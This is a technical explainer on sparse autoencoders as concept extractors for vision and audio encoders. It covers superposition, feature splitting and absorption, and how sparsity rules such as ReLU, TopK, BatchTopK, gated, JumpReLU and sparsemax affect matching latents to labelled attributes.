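# Sparse autoencoders as concept extractors for vision and audio encoders, and how to compare them

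## What a sparse autoencoder does with an encoder's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger, already trained network. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name, such as a striped texture or the sound of laughter. They first used SAEs this way on language models, and later on networks that process images and sound. To test whether the directions have such meanings, they compare the SAE's units, one for each direction, with properties that people have labelled by hand. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting these comparisons.

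### What the pretrained encoder supplies

The larger network is a pretrained encoder, a vision or audio network with frozen weights that turns an input into vectors. Two recurring vision examples are CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Both are commonly vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and hold one vector per patch at every layer. Each such vector is called an activation and is usually several hundred numbers long. Some studies use the vector for each patch, while others, such as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), use one vector for the whole image.

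*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) studies two audio models, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper learned several speech tasks from 680,000 hours of multilingual audio, and only its encoder matters here. HuBERT learned from 60,000 hours of English speech by predicting labels for hidden stretches of audio. Those labels came from its own previous round of training. Both models' encoders produce one activation per frame, a short slice of time.

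One way to read an activation is to treat each neuron as a detector for something. This sometimes works, but it often fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron does not appear to detect a subtle quality that these share, since images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

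Transformers give a further reason not to expect individual coordinates to be interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that coordinates are special only where something in the architecture makes them so, for instance a nonlinearity that acts on each one separately. The residual stream, the running vector that transformer layers read from and add to, has no such feature. You could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the network would produce the same output with entirely different coordinates. Many vision SAEs take their activations from the residual stream.

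### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents properties of its input ("features") as directions in activation space, and that it stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

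*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours in two dimensions, where red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The amount of green in an activation is read by taking its dot product with the green direction. For a pure red input, the result is $-\tfrac12$ instead of 0. This error is called interference, and a ReLU (the function that turns negative numbers into zero) removes it. If red and green are both present at full strength, each reads as $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. If all three colours are present at full strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no colour. The scheme therefore works only if the colours rarely occur together.

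Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks store more features when those features are active less often. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

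How far this carries over to CLIP or Whisper is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from toy models. Olah and colleagues describe a suggestive case in a real vision network, InceptionV1, which forms a clean car detector in one layer and then spreads the car signal in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) consider a network with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature only and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though there is no superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) also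 reports a mathematical result that random initialisation can leave neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than features.

However, an SAE only needs each activation to be roughly a sum of a few directions from some fixed collection, so the full hypothesis doesn't have to hold.

### The basic autoencoder

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers in it. The SAE turns it into a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, usually many more than $d$, and then turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

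$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each of the $n$ entries of the code is a latent. The second equation is easier to read when written out by columns. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i,$$

a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions, in which every latent that is zero drops out. The directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

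$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, puts a price on every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The decoder directions usually have length 1, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the code and stretching the directions. Later designs change the nonlinearity, the penalty or the structure of the dictionary and keep the rest.

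Take an invented SAE with $d = 3$ and $n = 4$, whose dictionary directions are $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0, -0.6)$. Let the encoding weights be the same four vectors, with $b_{\text{enc}} = -0.1$ for every latent and $b_{\text{dec}} = 0$. The activation $x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0)$ has dot products of 2.06, 0.08, 1.00 and −1.64 with the four directions. After subtracting 0.1 and applying the ReLU, the code is $z = (1.96, 0, 0.90, 0)$, so

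$$\hat{x} = 1.96\,d_1 + 0.90\,d_3 \approx (1.18, 1.57, 0.90).$$

The squared error is about 0.026, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty adds about 0.029. All three coordinates of the activation are nonzero, but the code uses only two directions. If we found, separately from this calculation, that latent 1 fires on striped textures and latent 3 on water, we could read the activation as "a lot of stripes, some water".

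An SAE's dictionary size is its number of latents, here 4. Its expansion factor is the dictionary size divided by the width of the activation, here 4/3. L0 is the number of active latents per input, averaged over a dataset; this input has 2. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction keeps. Real SAEs are much larger than this example. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, for expansion factors of 1 to 256. Aparin and colleagues chose 6,144 latents, an expansion factor of 8, with about 50 active per frame.

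Recovering a long vector from a short one is impossible in general. Sparsity makes it possible, but solving the problem exactly is still computationally intractable. An SAE computes a rough approximation with one matrix and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger algorithms partly because it scales to billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot access.

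### Recovering a labelled attribute

An attribute is a property that people have marked as present or absent in each image or recording. CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, has 312 attributes for the colour, shape and pattern of the bird's parts. Breast pattern, for example, has separate attributes for solid, spotted and striped. Each photograph is passed through the pretrained encoder and then the SAE, which gives a value for every latent. The SAE recovers "striped breast" if one latent, or a small group of latents, is above zero for the photographs with that label and not for the others.

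Audio requires an extra step because a label such as "laughter" generally applies to a whole clip, while the latents fire frame by frame. Aparin and colleagues use max-pooling, which gives each latent the highest value it reaches in any frame of the clip. A latent that fires for half a second of giggling in a long recording therefore counts as active for the whole clip. They report single latents that pick out laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. They found no reliable single latent for breathing or animal sounds.

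The standard baseline is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. For example, training a "striped breast" probe on CLIP activations of bird photographs finds the direction that best separates striped breasts from the rest. A high score shows that the attribute is linearly readable from the pretrained encoder, but it doesn't depend on the SAE at all. A probe can also be trained on the code $z$ instead of $x$. A k-sparse probe uses only $k$ chosen latents, which makes it a closer test of whether the SAE has isolated the attribute.

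### Feature splitting and feature absorption

A concept can be spread across several latents instead of having its own. This happens in feature splitting, when a larger dictionary divides a concept that a smaller one represented with a single latent. Bricken and colleagues found an example with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent that appeared to fire on all base64 text. Their 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

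Splitting is fairly harmless if you know to look for it, since the pieces together still cover the concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which might split into a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly region. This seems different from the base64 case, where the concept is present when any of the three latents fires. A striped belly needs both latents, because the stripes latent would also fire on striped wings and the belly latent on plain bellies. A scoring method that handles the base64 kind of split may not handle this one.

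Feature absorption is worse, because it makes a latent miss some inputs that contain its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B that appeared to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", fired there instead, and its decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to identify the first letter, so the "short" latent had been supplying that information in place of the general one.

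The L1 penalty in the loss encourages this. Suppose feature B never occurs without feature A, and the two have perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each must activate both whenever B is present, for an L1 penalty of 2. If B's latent instead takes the direction of A and B combined, A's latent can stay off. The combined vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 and the reconstruction is still perfect. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the broader feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. They report absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. Visual attributes have the same nested structure, so a "striped breast" latent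 could plausibly fail to fire on a heavily striped species that has its own latent.

### Where the method came from

SAEs address the problem of sparse coding, or sparse dictionary learning, which researchers studied before they applied it to neural networks. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025), Makhzani and Frey introduced k-sparse autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code, in 2013 to learn better image representations. Others applied them to word embeddings in 2018. The current wave of work began in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Cunningham and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used SAEs to extract readable units from language models. Much larger dictionaries followed in 2024, including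 Gemma Scope, the public Google DeepMind collection that Chanin and colleagues used for most of their work. Stevens and colleagues were among those who then applied SAEs to CLIP and DINOv2. In audio, Aparin and colleagues could identify only one research paper, on music, that preceded their own work on Whisper and HuBERT.

### No labels in the loss

The loss is computed from the activation, the reconstruction and the code, without any labels. An SAE can therefore achieve a low loss by reconstructing well with few active latents, even if none of its latents corresponds to a category that people use.

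The loss sometimes favors latents that don't match those categories. If a species in the photographs always has a striped breast, a brown back and a short bill, one latent for the species can reconstruct all three traits with one active unit instead of three. A latent can also be intelligible without matching any of the labels. Stevens and colleagues found one in CLIP that responds to the Rio de Janeiro skyline, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. A "Brazil" latent like this would get no credit in an evaluation against the 312 attributes of CUB.

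Klotz and colleagues conclude that agreement with human concepts has to be measured, because it can't be assumed from an SAE's architecture or reconstruction quality. The measurement can be hard to interpret, however. If no latent matches "striped breast", the pretrained encoder may never have represented the pattern, or it may have represented it well and the SAE divided the same information among its latents differently.

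## Choosing how the code is made sparse: ReLU, TopK, gated and JumpReLU designs

An SAE's encoding layer first gives each latent a number, its pre-activation:

$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. The designs in this section share the linear decoder and differ in the rule and in the loss that trains it. The rule affects any comparison with labelled attributes, because it determines for which photographs a latent counts as on. Two SAEs could have nearly identical dictionary directions and still disagree about which birds have a striped breast.

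Most of these rules come from 2024 papers on language models. The rules work on vectors from any source, so vision and audio researchers could adopt them unchanged. The rankings in those papers, however, are for language models and are not direct evidence of how the rules would rank on CLIP or Whisper.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The L1 penalty of the basic autoencoder has a side effect that is easiest to see with a single dictionary direction of length 1. Let $x$ be the amount of that direction in the activation, and $z$ the value of the latent. The loss is

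$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(x - z) + \lambda$. Setting this to zero gives

$$z = x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best value is 2.5, which has a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a total of 2.75. The correct value, 3, has no error but a penalty of 3. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Here it subtracts 0.5 from every response above 0.5 and sets smaller ones to zero, so weak responses lose proportionally more. An $x$ of 0.6, for example, becomes 0.1.

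So raising $\lambda$ to get a sparser code removes more of the weak responses, but it also shrinks the strong ones more.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage in language-model SAEs. They froze each trained decoder, kept the same latents active for every input, and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, the best values were higher on average than those the SAE had produced. SAEs with the TopK rule, described below, showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage doesn't explain all of it.

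Shrinkage alone does little harm to a matching score that depends only on whether a latent is above zero. False positives, a related problem, do more. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. With a plain ReLU, lowering the bias enough to remove them would also reduce every genuine response by the same amount.

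During training, the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each weight to lower the loss) reaches only the latents that are active, meaning nonzero, on the current input. The reconstruction error pushes each of these latents up or down, while the penalty pushes it down with constant strength.

The user has to choose $\lambda$, and values from different papers are hard to compare. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which still uses this design, sets $\lambda = 0.01$ for 8,192 latents on patch activations of 768 numbers, but its penalty is the mean of $|z|$ over the latents rather than the sum. If its squared error is also a mean over the 768 coordinates, as is usual, the equivalent $\lambda$ in the summed form is $0.01 \times 768 / 8192$, or about 0.0009. Comparing the resulting L0 is safer. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse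 Autoencoders* (2025) partly does this: it trains with the L1 penalty but uses L0 to choose among the trained SAEs.

### TopK

TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly. For each input it keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

Gao and colleagues took the TopK rule from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and applied it to large language models. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. In practice they also apply a ReLU after the selection, but this rarely changes the result because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.

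The TopK loss has no term that penalizes the size of the $k$ selected latents, so it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Only the selected latents receive a reconstruction gradient from a given input, so TopK SAEs usually have an auxiliary loss to revive latents that are never selected.

The user chooses $k$, and L0 is then exactly $k$, except in the rare case of too few positive values. This makes it easy to train several SAEs at the same sparsity. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of latents, so a photograph of clear sky must use as many as one of a crowded market. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design and say they would ideally constrain the average instead. The fixed $k$ also affects matching, because a "striped breast" latent can switch off when $k$ other latents have larger pre-activations, even though the stripes are as visible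 as before.

A TopK SAE also overfits to the $k$ used in training. When Gao and colleagues changed $k$ after training, reconstruction kept improving slightly past the training value and then became substantially worse. So reading the 128 largest latents of an SAE trained with $k = 32$ won't reliably give a fuller description of the input. Their partial remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction loss at a larger $k$. With the loss $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$, the SAE works at all the values of $k$ they tried, though it does slightly worse at the original $k$.

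### BatchTopK and the threshold that replaces it

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the TopK limit to the whole batch, the group of inputs that the SAE processes together in one training step, rather than to each input. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across all inputs and latents, so an input can use more or fewer than $k$ latents as long as the average is $k$. The loss is the same as for TopK, and the gradient again reaches only the selected values.

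*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which can be read as the penalty for using one more latent. TopK effectively sets a separate penalty for each input, at whatever level makes that input use exactly $k$ latents, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch. A value of 0.4 that would miss the cut in a busy photograph under TopK can therefore survive under BatchTopK if the other photographs have no larger values. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a rule very similar to BatchTopK at about the same time.

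In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with the fewest active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information. A patch of empty background might be the visual counterpart, though they tested only language models. They did not directly test whether people could interpret the latents, and relied instead on the design's similarity to TopK.

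A batch-level rule is awkward after training, because the code for a photograph would depend on which other photographs happened to be in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it at test time with one fixed threshold $\theta$. They take the smallest positive value that survives in each of a number of batches and average these:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big].$$

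A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$, regardless of the rest of the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still describes this as the standard procedure. But a fixed threshold no longer guarantees an average of $k$ active latents. If $\theta$ is estimated on ImageNet and the SAE is then applied to bird photographs, L0 may be higher or lower than $k$, so L0 should be measured again on the evaluation data.

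The shared budget also makes latents with very different typical magnitudes compete for places. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but extreme values displace latents that respond moderately and consistently. This could matter quite a lot for attributes, since a common one such as a brown back may well produce a moderate response in many photographs. To counter this, the paper first selects a pool of candidate latents, so that the rare spikes don't all enter the competition.

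### Gated SAEs

The gated design keeps an L1 penalty but restricts what it can affect. It comes from a 2024 conference paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They observed that a ReLU latent has two roles, to detect whether a feature is present and to estimate how much of it there is, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their encoding layer has a separate path for each:

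$$z_i = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi^{\text{gate}}_i > 0\big] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i\big).$$

The first factor is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The second gives the magnitude. Each path has its own weights and bias, so

$$\pi^{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi^{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}.$$

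Two full weight matrices would double the size of the encoding layer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by setting row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ to row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive factor $e^{r_i}$. Both paths then use the same direction, and the design adds only two parameters per latent, a scale and a second bias.

Training the gate takes some care. An open-or-closed step is flat everywhere except at the jump, so no gradient passes through it. The L1 penalty therefore acts on $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})$, the positive part of the gate's pre-activation. On its own, this penalty would simply push the gates shut. The loss needs a third term that makes the gate values useful for reconstruction:

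$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \big\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}) \big\rVert_1 + \big\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})\big) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

The third term decodes the gate values with a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient trains the gate but not the decoder. This matters because the gate values are subject to shrinkage. The ordinary reconstruction error trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The penalty still influences the magnitude path a little because the two paths share their directions, but the magnitude path's own scale and bias can restore the right size.

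Suppose, for example, that a latent has a gate bias of −0.5, a magnitude bias of 0 and a scale factor of 1. If the activation contains 3.0 of its direction, the gate value is 2.5 and the penalty applies to that, but the latent's output is still 3.0. If the activation contains 0.4, the gate stays closed and the output is 0. This is the same as passing the pre-activation through unchanged when it exceeds 0.5 and zeroing it otherwise. In general, the gated design with tied weights is equivalent to a threshold at

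$$\theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\, b_{\text{gate},i}.$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be systematically too small. On a one-layer language model, ReLU SAEs showed this bias, and it grew worse as $\lambda$ increased, while gated SAEs showed almost none. The result also held on the larger Pythia-2.8B.

As with the ReLU design, the user sets $\lambda$ and finds out the L0 afterwards. The extra pass through the decoder raises the compute of a training step by about 50%. Total training time usually rises by less, because much of it is spent producing or loading the pretrained network's activations.

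### JumpReLU

If a gated SAE amounts to a threshold for each latent, one could also learn the threshold directly. This is the JumpReLU design of *Jumping Ahead*:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0.$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, so each active latent costs $\lambda$ whatever its size.

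The single-direction example from the ReLU design shows why this avoids shrinkage. The loss is $x^2$ if the latent is off, and $\lambda$ if it is on at its best value, which is exactly $x$. The latent should therefore be on when $x > \sqrt{\lambda}$. With $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, its value is now 3 instead of 2.5. A real dictionary has overlapping directions, so the point above which turning a latent on lowers the loss differs between latents, which is why each has its own threshold.

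The difficulty is that the threshold appears only inside a step. For any particular activation, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes whether the latent is on, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over the whole dataset, however, the loss does change smoothly, because there are always some activations near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the derivative of this average loss is

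$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The expectation measures how much the latent helps reconstruction on borderline inputs. If this is less than $\lambda$, the latent isn't worth its cost there, and training raises the threshold. If it is more, training lowers it.

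They use straight-through gradients to estimate this derivative from a batch. The forward pass keeps the exact step, but the backward pass replaces it with an artificial slope in a narrow window around the threshold. With their rectangular kernel of bandwidth $\varepsilon$, only pre-activations within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\theta_i$ contribute. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, hardly any pre-activations fall in the window and the estimate is noisy. If it is too large, pre-activations that aren't close to the threshold bias the estimate. They found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well after rescaling the activations to a mean square of 1.

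The L0 penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds. All the other weights learn purely to reconstruct, much as in TopK.

The user must choose $\lambda$, the bandwidth and the starting thresholds. Bussmann and colleagues object that there is no way to specify L0 in advance, so that reaching a given level takes several training runs. When they tried to match averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents, they used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. They add that *Jumping Ahead* took the SAEs nearest to a desired sparsity and ended up comparing SAEs with quite different L0 values. But *Jumping Ahead* also offers a way around this, which is to replace the penalty with one that grows as the number of active latents moves away from a target:

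$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2.$$

So the objection applies to the plain version of the design.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of inputs than gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. In a matching test, though, a latent that fires on much of the dataset can overlap heavily with an unrelated attribute simply because the attribute is common too.

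### One example under four rules

This invented example uses two bird photographs and four latents, for a striped breast, a hooked bill, a white eye ring and a red crown. The first photograph is a close-up that plainly shows the first three attributes, and its pre-activations are (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5). The second shows a small, distant bird with only its striped breast discernible, and its pre-activations are (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0).

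| Rule | Close-up, three attributes | Distant bird, one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK makes one mistake on each photograph. The close-up shows three attributes, but TopK keeps only two latents, so it drops the eye ring. The distant bird shows only one attribute, but TopK must still keep two latents, so the "hooked bill" latent activates even though the bill isn't visible. A matching score would count the eye ring as a miss and the bill as a false positive.

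BatchTopK keeps four latents across the two photographs, three for the close-up and one for the distant bird. That split is correct here, but it depends on the batch. If the distant bird were paired with another photograph with the same pre-activations, each would keep two latents and the false "hooked bill" would return. Using a fixed threshold at test time removes this dependence. If the smallest surviving values in three batches were 0.30, 0.26 and 0.19, the threshold would be their mean, 0.25, and the distant bird would always keep one latent.

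JumpReLU sets every latent to zero for the distant bird, so the SAE reconstructs it as the fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. This is a miss if the 0.3 was a faint response to stripes, but if it was noise, the empty code is correct and the other rules keep an activation that should be dropped. JumpReLU also drops the eye ring from the close-up's code, although a JumpReLU SAE could have learned a lower threshold for that latent. A gated SAE with the same effective thresholds would give the same codes.

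The example uses the same pre-activations for every design so that only the rules differ. In practice, each design learns different weights and would produce different pre-activations for the same photographs.

It also makes BatchTopK look better than it may deserve, because the photograph with more attributes also has larger pre-activations. BatchTopK selects by the size of the pre-activations, so a close-up of one very distinctive object could take places away from a photograph of many faint ones. Apart from the biases, doubling an activation's length also doubles its pre-activations, so it takes more places under BatchTopK and passes more thresholds under JumpReLU. These differences in length do not affect TopK's selection. Gao and colleagues remove them by scaling every activation to length 1 before encoding it.

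### Letting the data set the budget

The designs so far require the user to choose the sparsity level, L0, either directly or through a penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0 for a given SAE and dataset, so the choice is not just a preference for more detail or more simplicity. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features into one latent, since this reconstructs more with fewer active latents. If it is too high, the SAE finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. They judge that most commonly used language-model SAEs have too low an L0. Gao and colleagues' results partly agree: when they tested single latents of GPT-2 SAEs against labelled text properties, scores rose with $k$ and then fell.

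Vision SAEs also show a trade-off. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on CLIP's whole-image vectors for ImageNet. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 increased explained variance from 0.775 to 0.873 but lowered the average monosemanticity score from 0.498 to 0.424. This score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another.

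Several designs set $k$, the number of active latents, separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and converts that estimate into a value of $k$. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) also selects $k$ dynamically. Another approach drops $k$ and lets the pre-activations determine how many latents are active.

#### Sparsemax

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, use a function called sparsemax. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and zeroes whatever falls below:

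$$z_i = \max(s_i - \tau, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ such that } \sum_i z_i = 1.$$

Each score $s_i$ measures the similarity between the activation and one concept vector in the dictionary. The decoder directions are the same concept vectors after another learned transformation. The only loss is the reconstruction error.

Sparsemax finds $\tau$ by sorting the scores from largest to smallest and adding latents as long as the next one would still end up above zero. With the close-up's pre-activations as scores, the first latent alone gives $\tau = 2.0$. The second score, 1.2, is below that, so the code is (1, 0, 0, 0). For the distant bird, all four latents stay in, including the red crown with a score of zero, so $\tau$ is −0.1 and the code is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Sparsemax therefore keeps one latent for the close-up and four for the distant bird, whereas BatchTopK kept three and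 one.

The reason is that sparsemax responds to the gaps between scores. Wang and colleagues reason that an input with many concepts has many comparable scores, while an input with one clear concept has one score far above the rest. That is plausible, but an input that matches nothing in particular also has comparable scores. The overall scale matters too. Multiplying the distant bird's scores by ten, to (3, 2, 1, 0), leaves only one latent active. The number of active latents is therefore still limited, but training sets the limit by learning how large the scores should be.

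The gradient reaches the surviving latents and couples them. With $m$ survivors, a small increase in one score raises $\tau$ by $1/m$ of that increase, which lowers the other survivors' values. A latent's value is therefore its share of a fixed total, and it can fall because another concept has become stronger.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' SAE used an average of 24 latents per sample. They suggest this figure as a guide for choosing $k$ in other designs, and tested it by retraining TopK and BatchTopK with $k = 24$ instead of 32. They then used CLIP to classify food photographs from Food101, replacing its internal activations with reconstructions from only the latents most often active for each class. BatchTopK's accuracy improved in every setting, mostly by a small margin. TopK's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 42.9% with ten latents per class, but fell from 8.6% to 1.0% with one latent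 and from 55.0% to 47.7% with the whole dictionary. Since they compared only two values of $k$ on one dataset, 24 is only a reasonable starting point for a similar SAE on CLIP patches.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) had already used sparsemax in an SAE, applying it to the distances between an activation and a set of learned prototypes, one per latent. It argues more broadly that every SAE design is based on an assumption about how concepts are laid out in activation space, and that the SAE will miss concepts that don't fit. Its own design is based on the assumption that different concepts lie at a distance from each other.

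#### Penalties added to TopK

Jacquier and colleagues keep TopK and add a penalty on the values before selection. One of the two penalties they tried, the off-support penalty, is an L1 penalty on the latents that were not selected for an input. In the example with $k = 2$, it would push down the close-up's 0.4 and the distant bird's 0.1 but not the selected values. The penalty is meant to make each latent either one of the strongest for an input or close to zero.

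The ratio penalty divides the sum of the values by their Euclidean length:

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\lVert a \rVert_2}, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi).$$

The square of this ratio is roughly the number of latents that matter. For the close-up it is $4.6^2 / 10.6 \approx 2.0$, and for the distant bird $0.6^2 / 0.14 \approx 2.6$. Multiplying all the values by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so the SAE has to lower the penalty by concentrating the code on fewer latents rather than by shrinking it.

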